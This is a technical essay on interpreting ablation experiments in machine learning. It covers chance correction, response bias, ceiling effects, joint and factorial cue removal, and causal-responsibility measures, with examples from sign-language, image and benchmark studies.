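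Correcting for chance can change a conclusion considerably. With only the face visible, the sign-language model keeps 63% of its raw accuracy but 14% of its accuracy above chance. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when images are removed from two visual question sets, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. A model kept 27% of its accuracy above chance on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse, compared with 83% and 85% of its raw accuracy. The corrected figures suggest that BLINK depends on images more than MathVerse does, whereas by raw accuracy both seemed to depend on them equally little. The correction assumes that a model without information picks each answer equally often, which the sign-language model often does not do.

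### Default answers

In American Sign Language, the signer's raised eyebrows can be the only difference between a yes–no question and the matching statement. Karabüklü and colleagues tested the model on 150 videos of statements, where it had to prefer the statement to the question. Its accuracy was between 0.95 and 0.97 in all nine conditions. Taken alone, this result suggests that the cues are extremely redundant, with the hands, the face and the body each sufficient.

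The opposite test, on 150 videos of yes–no questions, rules that out. Accuracy was between 0.04 and 0.15 because the model picks the statement almost regardless of what the video shows. Accuracy averaged over the two tests is between 0.51 and 0.54 in every condition. The model can barely tell questions from statements even with every cue present, so these results do not show that any cue is sufficient to tell them apart.

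These results also don't show that the model ignores the hands in these videos. Karabüklü and colleagues scored the model's full translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is to a reference. For the statement videos, masking the hands lowered this score from 0.51 to 0.27, while accuracy on the choice between statement and question fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The model relies on the hands to translate these sentences, but a test of one grammatical choice can't detect this when the model has a fixed preference on that choice.

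For negation, accuracy on 104 videos of positive sentences fell from 0.65 with all cues to 0.28 with only the body pose. Losing information should lower an unbiased model's accuracy only to 0.50, so a score of 0.28 suggests that the model defaults to the negated sentence when it lacks cues.

Signal-detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the tendency to favour one answer. Let H be the share of negated videos for which the model prefers the negated sentence, and FA the share of positive videos for which it does the same. Then

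d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity d′ is zero if the model cannot tell the two kinds of video apart. The criterion c is zero if it favours neither answer, and negative if it leans towards negation. Karabüklü and colleagues' accuracies give these values:

| Input left | Accuracy, negated videos | Accuracy, positive videos | d′ | c |
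|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| Hands and body | 0.77 | 0.66 | 1.15 | −0.16 |
| Hands only | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.24 |
| Face and body | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.08 | −0.45 |
| Face only | 0.69 | 0.29 | −0.06 | −0.52 |
| Body pose only | 0.68 | 0.28 | −0.12 | −0.53 |

Without the hands, sensitivity is close to zero and the lean towards negation is about twice as strong. With only the body pose, the model prefers the negated sentence for 68% of the negated videos and 72% of the positive ones. Almost none of the model's ability survives without the hands, although the results for negated videos alone would suggest that most of it does, since they fall only from 0.80 to 0.69.

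The preference may come largely from the part of the model that handles English, because one sentence can be more likely than the other whatever the video shows. Running the model on fully masked videos would measure this preference for each pair of sentences. The experimenter could then subtract the difference in surprisal on the masked video from the difference on the visible one to see how much the video changes the model's preference.

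Ye and colleagues deal with default answers by scoring the model on pairs of images that have the same question but different correct answers. In one pair, the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, and moving that point changes the answer from −1 to 6. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero. The sign-language test can't use this scoring as it stands, because it changes the English sentence and not the video. It would need recordings of the same sentence with and without negation.

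Some phenomena in the sign-language study have no test in which the opposite answer is correct. For conditionals, the model chooses between "if" and "when", and "if" is always right. In 50 of the videos, the signers marked the condition without the sign IF, mainly by raising their eyebrows. Accuracy was 0.68 with all cues and 0.76 with only the hands visible, although the hands carried no conditional marker. Either a general preference for "if" or clues in the rest of the sentence would explain the hands-only result. The experimenter would need videos of "when" sentences to distinguish between these explanations.

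### Floor and ceiling effects

Even when a model has no default answer, its accuracy can be misleading near the limits of the scale. Once accuracy is near chance, a floor effect hides the loss from removing another cue, as when the hands and then the face were removed from the sign-language model's input. While accuracy is still near 100%, a ceiling effect hides a loss of evidence.

Psychologists have run into the same problem with the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Some of the experiments surveyed in *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* found that the difficulty of the first target changed the size of the blink, and others did not. In every study that found this interaction, the accuracy curves for the different difficulties converged close to 100%, while in the others they stayed roughly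 parallel. This suggests that the 100% limit on accuracy produced the apparent interaction.

Ceilings can make cues look redundant in the same way. Suppose a model is right whenever its score plus standard normal noise is above zero. The score is 3 with both cues present, and removing either cue lowers it by 1.

| Cues removed | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 99.9% |
| One | 2 | 97.7% |
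| Both | 1 | 84.1% |

Each cue contributes the same amount to the score whether or not the other is present, but removing one lowers accuracy by about 2 points and removing both lowers it by about 16. The answers are robust to losing either cue even though the cues' effects on the score are additive. To distinguish this from redundancy in the score itself, the experimenter can record the score or use harder inputs on which the model starts well below 100% accuracy.

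The same calculation gives a rough check on the UrbanCars results. If each conflict lowered an underlying score of this kind by a fixed amount, Alavi's network would have about 62% accuracy with both conflicts, whereas adding the two accuracy losses predicts 80%. Its actual accuracy was 37.1%, so a ceiling effect could explain part of the extra loss with both conflicts, but probably not all of it.

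### Retraining the sign-language model

To test whether accuracy fell only because masked videos were unlike the training data, Karabüklü and colleagues trained two new versions of the model, one on videos without the face and one on videos with only the hands. They tested each version on the kind of video it was trained on. The table compares these versions with the original model, which was given masked videos only at test time.

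| Phenomenon | All cues | No face: masked | No face: retrained | Hands only: masked | Hands only: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Fingerspelling | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Questions with who, what, when etc. | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Conditionals with hand and face cues | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Retraining makes little difference for numbers and fingerspelling. This supports the view that the original model lost useful information when its face input was removed. Karabüklü and colleagues conclude more generally that unfamiliar input does not explain their results, because retraining brought no consistent improvement.

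However, the control covers only conditions in which the hands remain visible, and the largest losses came from masking the hands. Those losses could still be partly due to unfamiliar input. Unfamiliar input is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the hands are so central to signing, but a placebo that greys out a similar area elsewhere in the frame would help to show how much it contributes.

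On questions with words such as "who" and "when", masking the face at test time left accuracy at 0.76, but the model trained without the face reached only 0.54. Unfamiliar input cannot explain this gap, since masking did not lower the original model's accuracy. The face may help a model learn these signs during training even if the trained model can do without it. Alternatively, the new model may have learned a different default or turned out worse on these questions by chance. Repeated training runs would help separate these explanations.

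On conditionals, the model trained without the face scored 0.89, better than the original model with every cue. It may have learned to read the sign IF more reliably, or to prefer "if" more strongly. The test cannot distinguish the two, because "if" is always the right answer.

### Keeping only shape, texture or colour

Burgert and colleagues ran joint ablations on photographs as a check on their single ones. They used ResNet-50 networks that had first learned from ImageNet and then received further training on smaller image collections, and they removed two of three cues at a time:

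- To keep only shape, they smoothed the texture and converted the image to grey.
- To keep only texture, they shuffled patches of the image and converted it to grey.
- To keep only colour, they shuffled the patches and smoothed the texture.

With three cues, removing two at once is the same test as keeping only one. Burgert and colleagues gradually strengthened the edits and measured accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is accuracy on the original images. The networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and lost almost all their accuracy with only colour. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the relative importance of the cues is stable even when two are removed at once.

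The low rank of colour fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that converting images to grey did less damage than blurring or distorting them in all ten networks they tested. The order of shape and texture is less certain because it depends on which edits are used and how strong they are, as the dispute between the two groups showed. The keep-one conditions also isolate cues imperfectly. Smoothing leaves some texture in the shape-only images, which could make shape look more sufficient than it is.

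Even a reliable ranking would not rule out redundancy. The table below gives the accuracy of two invented models on the same scale. In the first, shape contributes 0.6, texture 0.3 and colour 0.1, and the contributions are additive. In the second, shape and texture can largely replace each other.

| Cues left | Separate contributions | Shape and texture redundant |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |
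| Texture and colour (no shape) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Shape and colour (no texture) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Shape and texture (no colour) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Shape only | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Texture only | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Colour only | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In both models, shape ranks above texture and texture above colour, whether the experimenter removes one cue or two. Removing shape and texture together causes a loss of 0.90 in both. In the first model, this equals the sum of the single losses, 0.60 and 0.30. In the second, the single losses are 0.20 and 0.10, so most of the loss appears only when both cues are removed. The two models differ in the sizes of their losses, which a ranking leaves out. To look for redundancy in the photographs, an experimenter would compare each joint loss with the corresponding single losses, using edits of the same strength.

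Burgert and colleagues' single ablations offer tentative evidence that backup cues exist. Networks trained from scratch on the smaller collections were more sensitive to mild shuffling than networks pretrained on ImageNet, but in several cases they were less sensitive to severe shuffling. Burgert and colleagues infer that these networks rely on texture or colour when little shape remains. The effect was strongest on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs, where colour and petal texture could plausibly identify many species. If the inference is right, removing texture or colour from these images should reduce performance more after severe shuffling than before it.

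## What removing all suspected cues at once does and does not show

When an experimenter removes every listed cue from the same input, the behaviour can vanish, weaken or persist. Each result supports a conclusion about the list as a whole but provides very little evidence about any single cue.

### If the behaviour vanishes

Suppose a model gives a certain answer when cues A, B and D are present but not when all three are removed. If the edits did no other damage, at least one of the three cues affected the output in that context. This is because removing the cues one at a time would have to change the output at some step, and the cue removed at that step would have made a difference given what was left.

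When cues are removed one after another, the cue whose removal loses the answer can depend on the order. If either A or B is enough for the answer and D does nothing, removing A, then B, then D loses the answer when B is removed, but removing B first loses it when A is removed. Removing all the listed cues at once therefore shows that at least one of them mattered, but not which one or how many. It also doesn't show that the listed cues are enough for the answer, since they may work only together with something unlisted that stayed in the input.

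Many explanations fit this result. Three cues have eight subsets, and the experimenter has tested only the full set and the empty one. Each of the other six may or may not produce the answer, so 2^6 = 64 patterns are still possible. For k cues, the number of possible patterns is 2^(2^k − 2), which is 16,384 for four cues. Even if removing a cue can never restore a lost answer, 18 patterns remain possible for three cues.

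The conclusion also assumes that the loss of the cues caused the change. Random variation between runs must be too small to explain it, the edits must not have removed an unlisted cue, and the model must not be reacting to the edit itself. A medical test shows how the last assumption can fail. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying image. With the image removed, the language model GPT-4o got 3.4% right, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often refused to answer. Its score therefore doesn't show how many questions it could have answered from the text.

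### Four models that give the same result

The table below compares four models that all stop giving the answer when cues A, B and D are removed together (the joint edit). A 1 means the model still gives the answer. The fourth model uses none of the cues and fails only because the joint edit disturbs so much of the input. The last column shows the results of a placebo edit as extensive as the joint edit.

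| What the model uses | All three removed | Only A removed | Only B removed | Placebo for the joint edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B (D idle) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None (edit damage) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so the three extra conditions are enough to tell these four models apart:

| Pair of models | Condition that separates them |
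|---|---|
| "A only" and "A and B" | Remove B alone |
| "A only" and "A or B" | Remove A alone |
| "A and B" and "A or B" | Remove A alone, or B alone |
| "A only" and edit damage | Remove A alone, or run the placebo |
| "A and B" and edit damage | Remove A alone or B alone, or run the placebo |
| "A or B" and edit damage | Run the placebo |

The last pair is the hardest to separate, since leave-one-out tests cannot tell redundancy from accumulated damage.

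These conditions identify the right model only if the four models are the only candidates. A model that uses "A or B or D" would produce the same row as "A or B". Removing A and B while leaving D distinguishes those two, but it doesn't distinguish "A or B" from "A or (B and D)". That requires removing A and D while leaving B. To show that D has no effect in any context, the experimenter has to compare the output with and without D for all four combinations of A and B, which takes all eight conditions.

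### If the behaviour weakens

When a loss is partial, the behaviour has often vanished on some inputs and persisted on others. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The model's answer must have changed from right to wrong on at least 30% of the inputs, but it may have done so on 40% and changed from wrong to right on the other 10%. Comparing the answers on each input and its edited version shows which happened. On every input where the answer changed, at least one listed cue mattered, under the same assumptions as before.

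If the score for a single input falls but doesn't reach its baseline, the listed cues affected the score in that context, and something else supports the rest. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) gives an example at the level of whole benchmarks. It tests 14 models on four-option questions about material with pictures and sound. The models score about 45 to 55 points above chance with everything present, and 9.2 to 22.8 points above chance (16 on average) with only the question and the answer options.

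The paper concludes that shortcuts in the text account for less than half of the models' normal performance. Its figures show that the models need the pictures or the sound for most of their success, and that they can get about 16 points from the text alone. But the figures don't show how the models got those 16 points when they also had the pictures and sound, which may have been enough to give the same answers without the text.

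### If the behaviour persists

If the output persists after all the listed cues are removed, those cues, taken together, were not necessary in that context. The output may persist because the removal was incomplete, because an unlisted cue is sufficient, or because the model gives that output by default, whatever the input contains.

To check for incomplete removal, the experimenter can remove the cues with a different operator, or train a separate model to recover a removed cue from the edited inputs. If that model succeeds, traces of the cue remain. To check for a default answer, the experimenter can replace the remaining content with content from inputs that call for a different answer. A default answer stays the same, but an answer based on an unlisted cue or a trace of a listed one should change.

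A test meant to remove every cue can easily leave one in by accident. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the picture and the question, they still showed the model the answer options and asked it to choose the most plausible, so it could succeed by using the options alone. *Modality Fault Lines* includes two controls for this, one that shows the model only the four options and another that changes their order.

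Unlisted cues can be harder to find. In the medical test, most models scored well above chance without the images clinicians considered essential. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* suggests that the models exploited answer frequencies, words that tend to occur together, or memorised questions and answers. Removing only the image leaves all of these cues available.

One way to look for such cues is to train a model on the remaining input. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) trains a model on the text of visual benchmarks and tests it on held-out questions. Training raised accuracy without images by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, so the text of both contains patterns that a model can learn. Training helped little on MMMU, which requires more specialist knowledge, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3%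 of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o may have relied on general knowledge or memorised questions, which this kind of training would not reveal.

A model may still use the listed cues even if its output persists when all of them are removed. An unlisted cue may be enough to produce the same output, in which case the listed cues could still drive the output whenever that cue is absent. Two listed cues can also cancel each other out. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is positive, and the score starts at 1, rises by 2 if A is present and falls by 2 if B is present. The full input scores 1, and so does the input without either cue. Removing A alone gives −1 and changes the answer. An effect in a leave-one-out test is therefore still evidence that the model uses the cue, even if a joint ablation has no effect.

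### Conditional necessity and actual causation

Philosophers and lawyers have long studied the same problem as "actual causation", the question of what caused a particular event. Many courts use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the test's weakness with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire, so neither passes the but-for test. In the same way, neither cue in an "or" model passes a leave-one-out test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that most causal methods for studying neural networks have this weakness.

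The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that allows the investigator to change other circumstances first. The fire depends on the lightning once the match is out of the way, so the lightning is a cause. For cues in an input, their definition amounts to conditional necessity. A is a cause of the output if there is a set R of other cues for which two things hold:

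- While A is present, the output survives the removal of R and of any part of R.
- When A and R are both gone, the output changes.

If A is already necessary in the full input, R is empty. In the "or" model where D has no effect, R is {B} for cue A and {A} for cue B, and no such set exists for D. The full definition also covers events between cause and effect, which an experimenter who edits only the input cannot control.

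*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the definition, which lets the investigator hold other circumstances fixed only as they actually were. Under this version, neither A nor B alone is a cause of the "or" model's output, but the pair is. Under the earlier version, A is a cause by itself. Both versions exclude D, and the ablation results are the same under either.

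An older answer, the NESS test, comes from tort law. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright developed it from the 1980s onwards. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the result but would not be sufficient without that condition. In the "or" model, {A} is sufficient and the empty set is not, so A passes, and B passes for the same reason. D fails because any sufficient set that contains D also contains A or B and remains sufficient without D.

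Beckers (2020) explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that Wright calls a condition weakly necessary if at least one sufficient set of conditions would not be sufficient without it, whatever other sufficient sets exist. Leave-one-out tests check for strong necessity, which means that the result would not have occurred without the condition.

"Necessary" is ambiguous even within the NESS test. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) distinguishes two readings. A condition may be necessary because the set stops being sufficient when the condition is dropped, which resembles removing a cue, or when it takes some contrasting value, which resembles reversing a cue. Combining these readings with several meanings of "sufficient" yields six definitions of actual causation, including the later version of Halpern and Pearl's.

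### Objections to these accounts

Halpern objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". Suppose that Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoned tea and the drinking still seem sufficient for her death, so the test appears to make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that the sufficient set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, a condition that was not met. Halpern replies that the set is just as sufficient without that condition, because Pamela dies either way.

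Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, argue that Wright can exclude the poison only by requiring a specifically causal kind of sufficiency, and that this risks defining causation in terms of itself. Beckers answers that equations describing how each event depends on others can serve as Wright's causal laws. The circularity matters less for ablation because the experimenter can measure sufficiency by running the model.

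A keep-one test tries a cue only when the other listed cues are missing, but Beckers counts a set as sufficient only if it produces the result whatever values the other variables take. If B blocks the effect of A, then A produces the output alone but not when B is present, so A passes the test without being sufficient in Beckers's sense.

Fumerton and Kress also show that an unrestricted choice of conditions can make almost anything a cause. Let N be all the conditions that led to a house fire, and suppose that the owner was wearing a blue shirt. The statement "either the owner was not wearing a blue shirt, or N" is true, but it doesn't guarantee the fire. Adding the fact that the owner was wearing a blue shirt implies N, which does guarantee the fire, so the shirt becomes a necessary element of a sufficient set. They propose excluding conditions that contain a sufficient condition. An experimenter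 who fixes a list of simple cues in advance avoids the problem.

The main difficulty with Halpern and Pearl's definition is that it can allow far-fetched circumstances. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The equations are the same as for the forest fire, since either the assassin's restraint or the antidote is enough for survival, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause even though there was no poison. Halpern responds by considering only circumstances at least as normal as the actual ones, which excludes a poisoning. He acknowledges that this gives the investigator a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking of what is normal can rule out any cause.

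If cues A and B always occur together in real use, the model will never receive an input in which B is missing and A decides the answer. A's conditional necessity is still a fact about the model, but it has little bearing on how the model behaves in practice.

### Degree of responsibility

In the forest-fire example, the lightning counts as a cause whether the fire needed both it and the match or only one of them. To distinguish such cases, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a degree of responsibility,

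r = 1 / (1 + m)

where m is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive. If something is not a cause at all, r is zero. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one winning vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

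For cues, m is the smallest number of others that the experimenter must remove, without losing the output, before the cue becomes necessary. Here are the values for the four models from earlier:

| What the model uses | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B (D idle) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| None (edit damage once all three are removed) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

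The last row shows why the placebo has to come first. The model uses none of the cues, but an experimenter who skipped the placebo would calculate a responsibility of 1/3 for each cue.

The measure also does not count the ways a cue can become decisive, as *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out. Suppose a model gives an answer if A is present, or if B and D are both present. Each cue becomes decisive once one other cue is removed, so each has a responsibility of 1/2, even though A can produce the answer alone and neither B nor D can. The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, which averages the difference a cue makes over every order in which the cues could be added. This gives A 2/3 and B and D 1/6 each.

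Halpern accepts that the original measure is naive. He suggests that responsibility might fall faster as m grows, or depend on how many different changes make something decisive. He also notes that the result depends on which changes are allowed. In the first section's weighted-sum model, A adds 3 points, B adds 2 and the answer needs 3. If the experimenter can only keep or remove A, B never matters and has a responsibility of zero. But if the experimenter can weaken A to 1.5 points, the total is 3.5 with B and 1.5 without it. B is then decisive after one change, and its responsibility rises to 1/2. Anyone reporting a degree of responsibility therefore has to state which changes were allowed.

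### Parallel use and fallback use

Testing every subset of cues A and B cannot show whether a model uses them in parallel or uses B only as a fallback. A parallel model uses A and B together and gives the answer if either is present. A fallback model uses A when it is present and B only when A is missing. Both models give the answer when at least one cue is present, and neither gives it when both are removed, so their outputs are the same on every subset.

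Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that rejects all women without checking their credit and rejects men only if their credit is bad. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies for a loan and is refused. A second bank checks every applicant's gender and credit and rejects anyone who is a woman or has bad credit. The two banks make the same decision about every applicant, but Alice's credit played no part in the first bank's decision because that bank never checked it.

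Urbaniak and colleagues reach that verdict by considering a step inside the decision process, whether the applicant failed a credit check. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If that fact stays fixed and her gender changes, she gets the loan, whereas changing her credit never helps. Someone who sees only applications and decisions cannot run this test.

*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) states that two systems with the same inputs and outputs need not have the same causes. Halpern makes the same point with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. A description that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot distinguish this from two rocks hitting at once, and it gives each child a responsibility of 1/2. Once the description includes which rock hit the bottle, Billy's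 responsibility is zero. A responsibility of 1/2 for each of two cues may therefore be wrong if one of them is only a fallback.

Making the cues disagree sometimes helps. Suppose that each cue can point to answer X or answer Y, and compare four models:

| Input | A first, then B | B first, then A | Parallel, A stronger | Parallel, B stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to X | X | X | X | X |
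| A points to X, B missing | X | X | X | X |
| B points to X, A missing | X | X | X | X |
| Both missing | default | default | default | default |
| A points to X, B to Y | X | Y | X | Y |

Making the cues conflict shows which one the output follows, but each outcome fits both a parallel model and a fallback model. Recording the score can narrow this down. Suppose a parallel model adds 3 points for A and 2 for B, but caps the score at 2. It scores 2 with either cue or both and 0 with neither, so removing cues can't distinguish it from a fallback model that gives 2 points whenever it finds a cue. If B is reversed, the parallel model's score falls to 3 − 2 = 1, whereas a fallback model that checks A first still scores 2. A drop therefore rules out a model that never checks B when A is present. It doesn't prove that B contributed when the cues agreed, because a model might check B in both cases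 but use it only to detect disagreement.

The same limit applies to keep-one tests. If a network still labels a car image "urban" when only the background is left, the background is enough to produce that label. But when the car was visible, the network may have used its shape instead of the background.

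## Testing every subset of a few cues

When there are only a few cues, the experimenter can run the model on every combination of them, which statisticians call a full factorial design. Each cue is a factor with two levels, kept and removed, so k cues give 2^k conditions. The results show exactly how the output depends on the listed cues, for the inputs and removal method used.

The cost limits the design to a few cues. With 200 inputs, the numbers of runs are:

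| Cues | Subsets | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 32 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 204,800 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 210 million |

At one run per second, ten cues take a little over two days and twenty take more than six years. Placebo edits add to these times, as do repeated runs if the model's answers vary.

### An example with three cues

Suppose that a model answers "yes" if (A and B) or C, and that the full input contains all three cues.

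| Cues left | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | Full input |
| B, C | yes | Remove A |
| A, C | yes | Remove B |
| A, B | yes | Remove C |
| A | no | Keep only A |
| B | no | Keep only B |
| C | yes | Keep only C |
| None | no | Remove everything |

No leave-one-out test changes the answer, and C is the only cue that passes its keep-one test. An experimenter who judges each cue by its own two tests will conclude that the model relies on C and will miss A and B.

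The table does show that A and B work together, because the answer is still "yes" when C is removed, although neither A nor B produces it alone. With three cues, then, the mistake is to read the results one cue at a time. With a fourth cue D that has no effect, the single-cue tests are no longer enough. They show that A, B and D together produce the answer without C and that none of them does so alone, but not whether all three are needed or only two. The experimenter has to test the pairs to find out.

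Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested every subset of the cues because they expected some to be redundant. They measured how well two language models predict programmers' answers in nine studies of code comprehension. The prompts contained a task description, the code, and the participant's earlier tasks and answers. The description and the earlier answers can each reveal which responses are allowed, so a model might need only one of them.

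In four of the nine studies, removing any one source made little difference. Predictions were worst when the description and the earlier answers were removed, leaving only the code. They were worse than with all three sources removed, so removing a cue can sometimes restore performance.

### Minimal sets and hitting sets

A set of cues is sufficient if it preserves the output when the experimenter removes all the other listed cues. In the example, five sets are sufficient, but only {A,B} and {C} are minimal, because each of the others remains sufficient without one of its cues. A set is contrastive if removing it changes the output. The minimal contrastive sets are {A,C} and {B,C}.

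Each minimal sufficient set is enough on its own for the model to answer "yes", so a contrastive set has to include at least one cue from every minimal sufficient set. Removing A and C works because A is part of {A,B} and C is the only member of {C}. This makes {A,C} a hitting set of {A,B} and {C}, meaning that it shares at least one member with each. It is a minimal hitting set because, without A or without C, it would share nothing with one of the two sets. The minimal sufficient sets are likewise minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets {A,C} and {B,C}. {C} shares C with both, and {A,B} shares A with the first and B with the second.

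*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this relation for explanations of classifiers in general. For ablations, the proof is short if removing a cue never restores a lost answer:

- Suppose that a sufficient set S and a contrastive set R have no cue in common. Removing R leaves all of S in place, so the answer survives. But R is contrastive, so the answer must change. This is a contradiction, so S and R must share a cue.
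- Suppose that a set H shares a cue with every contrastive set. The cues outside H then cannot form a contrastive set, so removing all of them preserves the answer. H is therefore sufficient.

The sufficient sets are thus exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, meaning the sets that share at least one cue with every contrastive set. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same holds with "sufficient" and "contrastive" swapped. The rule "(A and B) or C" can also be written as "(A or C) and (B or C)", which shows that the minimal contrastive sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

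Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example with the same structure and five features. Their classifier answers "minus" if features 1 and 2 both equal 1. Otherwise it answers "plus" if feature 3 differs from 1 and "minus" if feature 3 equals 1. When every feature equals 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {3}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {1,3} and {2,3}. Features 4 and 5 are in none of these sets. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set, so either complete list identifies every cue that can matter in that context.

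The proof fails if removing more cues can restore the original answer. The previous section's model of two cancelling cues still outputs "yes" when both cues are removed, so the empty set is sufficient. Removing A alone changes the answer, so {A} is contrastive, but the empty set has no cue in common with it.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's definition avoids this problem by counting a set as sufficient only if it guarantees the answer whatever values the other features take. For ablations, the set must preserve the answer both alone and in combination with any of the other cues. The empty set then fails because adding B gives "no", and {A} becomes the minimal sufficient set. If a set also counts as contrastive whenever removing some part of it changes the answer, the hitting-set relation holds for every model. A full factorial design already includes all the runs needed to check both definitions.

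The problem returns when results vary randomly. An experimenter may call a set sufficient if it preserves the answer at least 90% of the time. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that for a single input, adding a feature to such a set can push it below the threshold. The two lists may then not match.

### Interactions and the Möbius expansion

The interaction between two cues measures how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects. If f is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then

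I(A,B) = f({A,B}) − f({A}) − f({B}) + f(∅)

The interaction is 1 if the answer needs both cues, −1 if either is enough, and zero if their contributions add up. The loss from removing both cues from the full input, minus the losses from removing each one alone, is the same number with the opposite sign. The extra loss of 43 points on UrbanCars is therefore an interaction of −43 points.

In the "(A and B) or C" model, the interaction between A and B is 1 when C is missing. When C is present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. An interaction that depends on a third cue in this way is a three-way interaction, here 0 − 1 = −1. The Möbius expansion gives every set of cues S its own term:

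m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, and |S| is the number of cues in S. As *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) explains, these are the only numbers that reproduce the output for every set when the terms of all its subsets are added up. Three terms in the example are not zero: m({C}) = 1, m({A,B}) = 1 and m({A,B,C}) = −1. If each letter equals 1 when its cue is present and 0 when it is missing, then

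f = AB + C − ABC

The last term prevents double counting when both routes to "yes" are open.

The expansion changes if it starts with every cue present instead of every cue missing. If a, b and c equal 1 when the experimenter has removed the corresponding cue, the loss is ac + bc − abc. Its positive terms are the minimal contrastive sets, whereas those of f were the minimal sufficient sets. A and C interact in this formula but not in f, because this one starts with B present and f starts with B missing. An experimenter who reports an interaction between two cues should therefore say whether the others were present or removed.

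Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured how instructions about output format, persona and urgency interact. Each kind of instruction had three levels, and they tested all 27 combinations on the same 164 programming problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems without any of these instructions. For a prompt that combined the JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency, adding up the separate effects predicted 85.4%, but the model solved 73.2%, which is 12.2 points fewer.

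Jadhav and colleagues call this gap a three-way interaction. But their prediction includes only single effects, so the gap combines three pairwise interactions with the three-way one, and a single pair could be responsible for all of it. The data from their 27 conditions can separate these interactions. Redundancy alone doesn't explain the result. If the instructions only duplicated each other's benefits, the combination should have scored at least as high as JSON alone, which reached 79.3%. The instructions seem to have interfered with each other.

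### Running half of the subsets

Researchers often save runs by using a fractional factorial design, which tests a balanced selection of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five changes to how small language models are built and trained, tested 16 of the 32 combinations. The drawback is aliasing, which means that researchers cannot separate certain effects using only the selected runs.

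Aliasing can hide a redundancy completely. In the table below, each cue's estimated effect in the "(A and B) or C" model is the average output with the cue minus the average output without it.

| Subsets tested | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C}, {A,B,C} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None, {A,B}, {A,C}, {B,C} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
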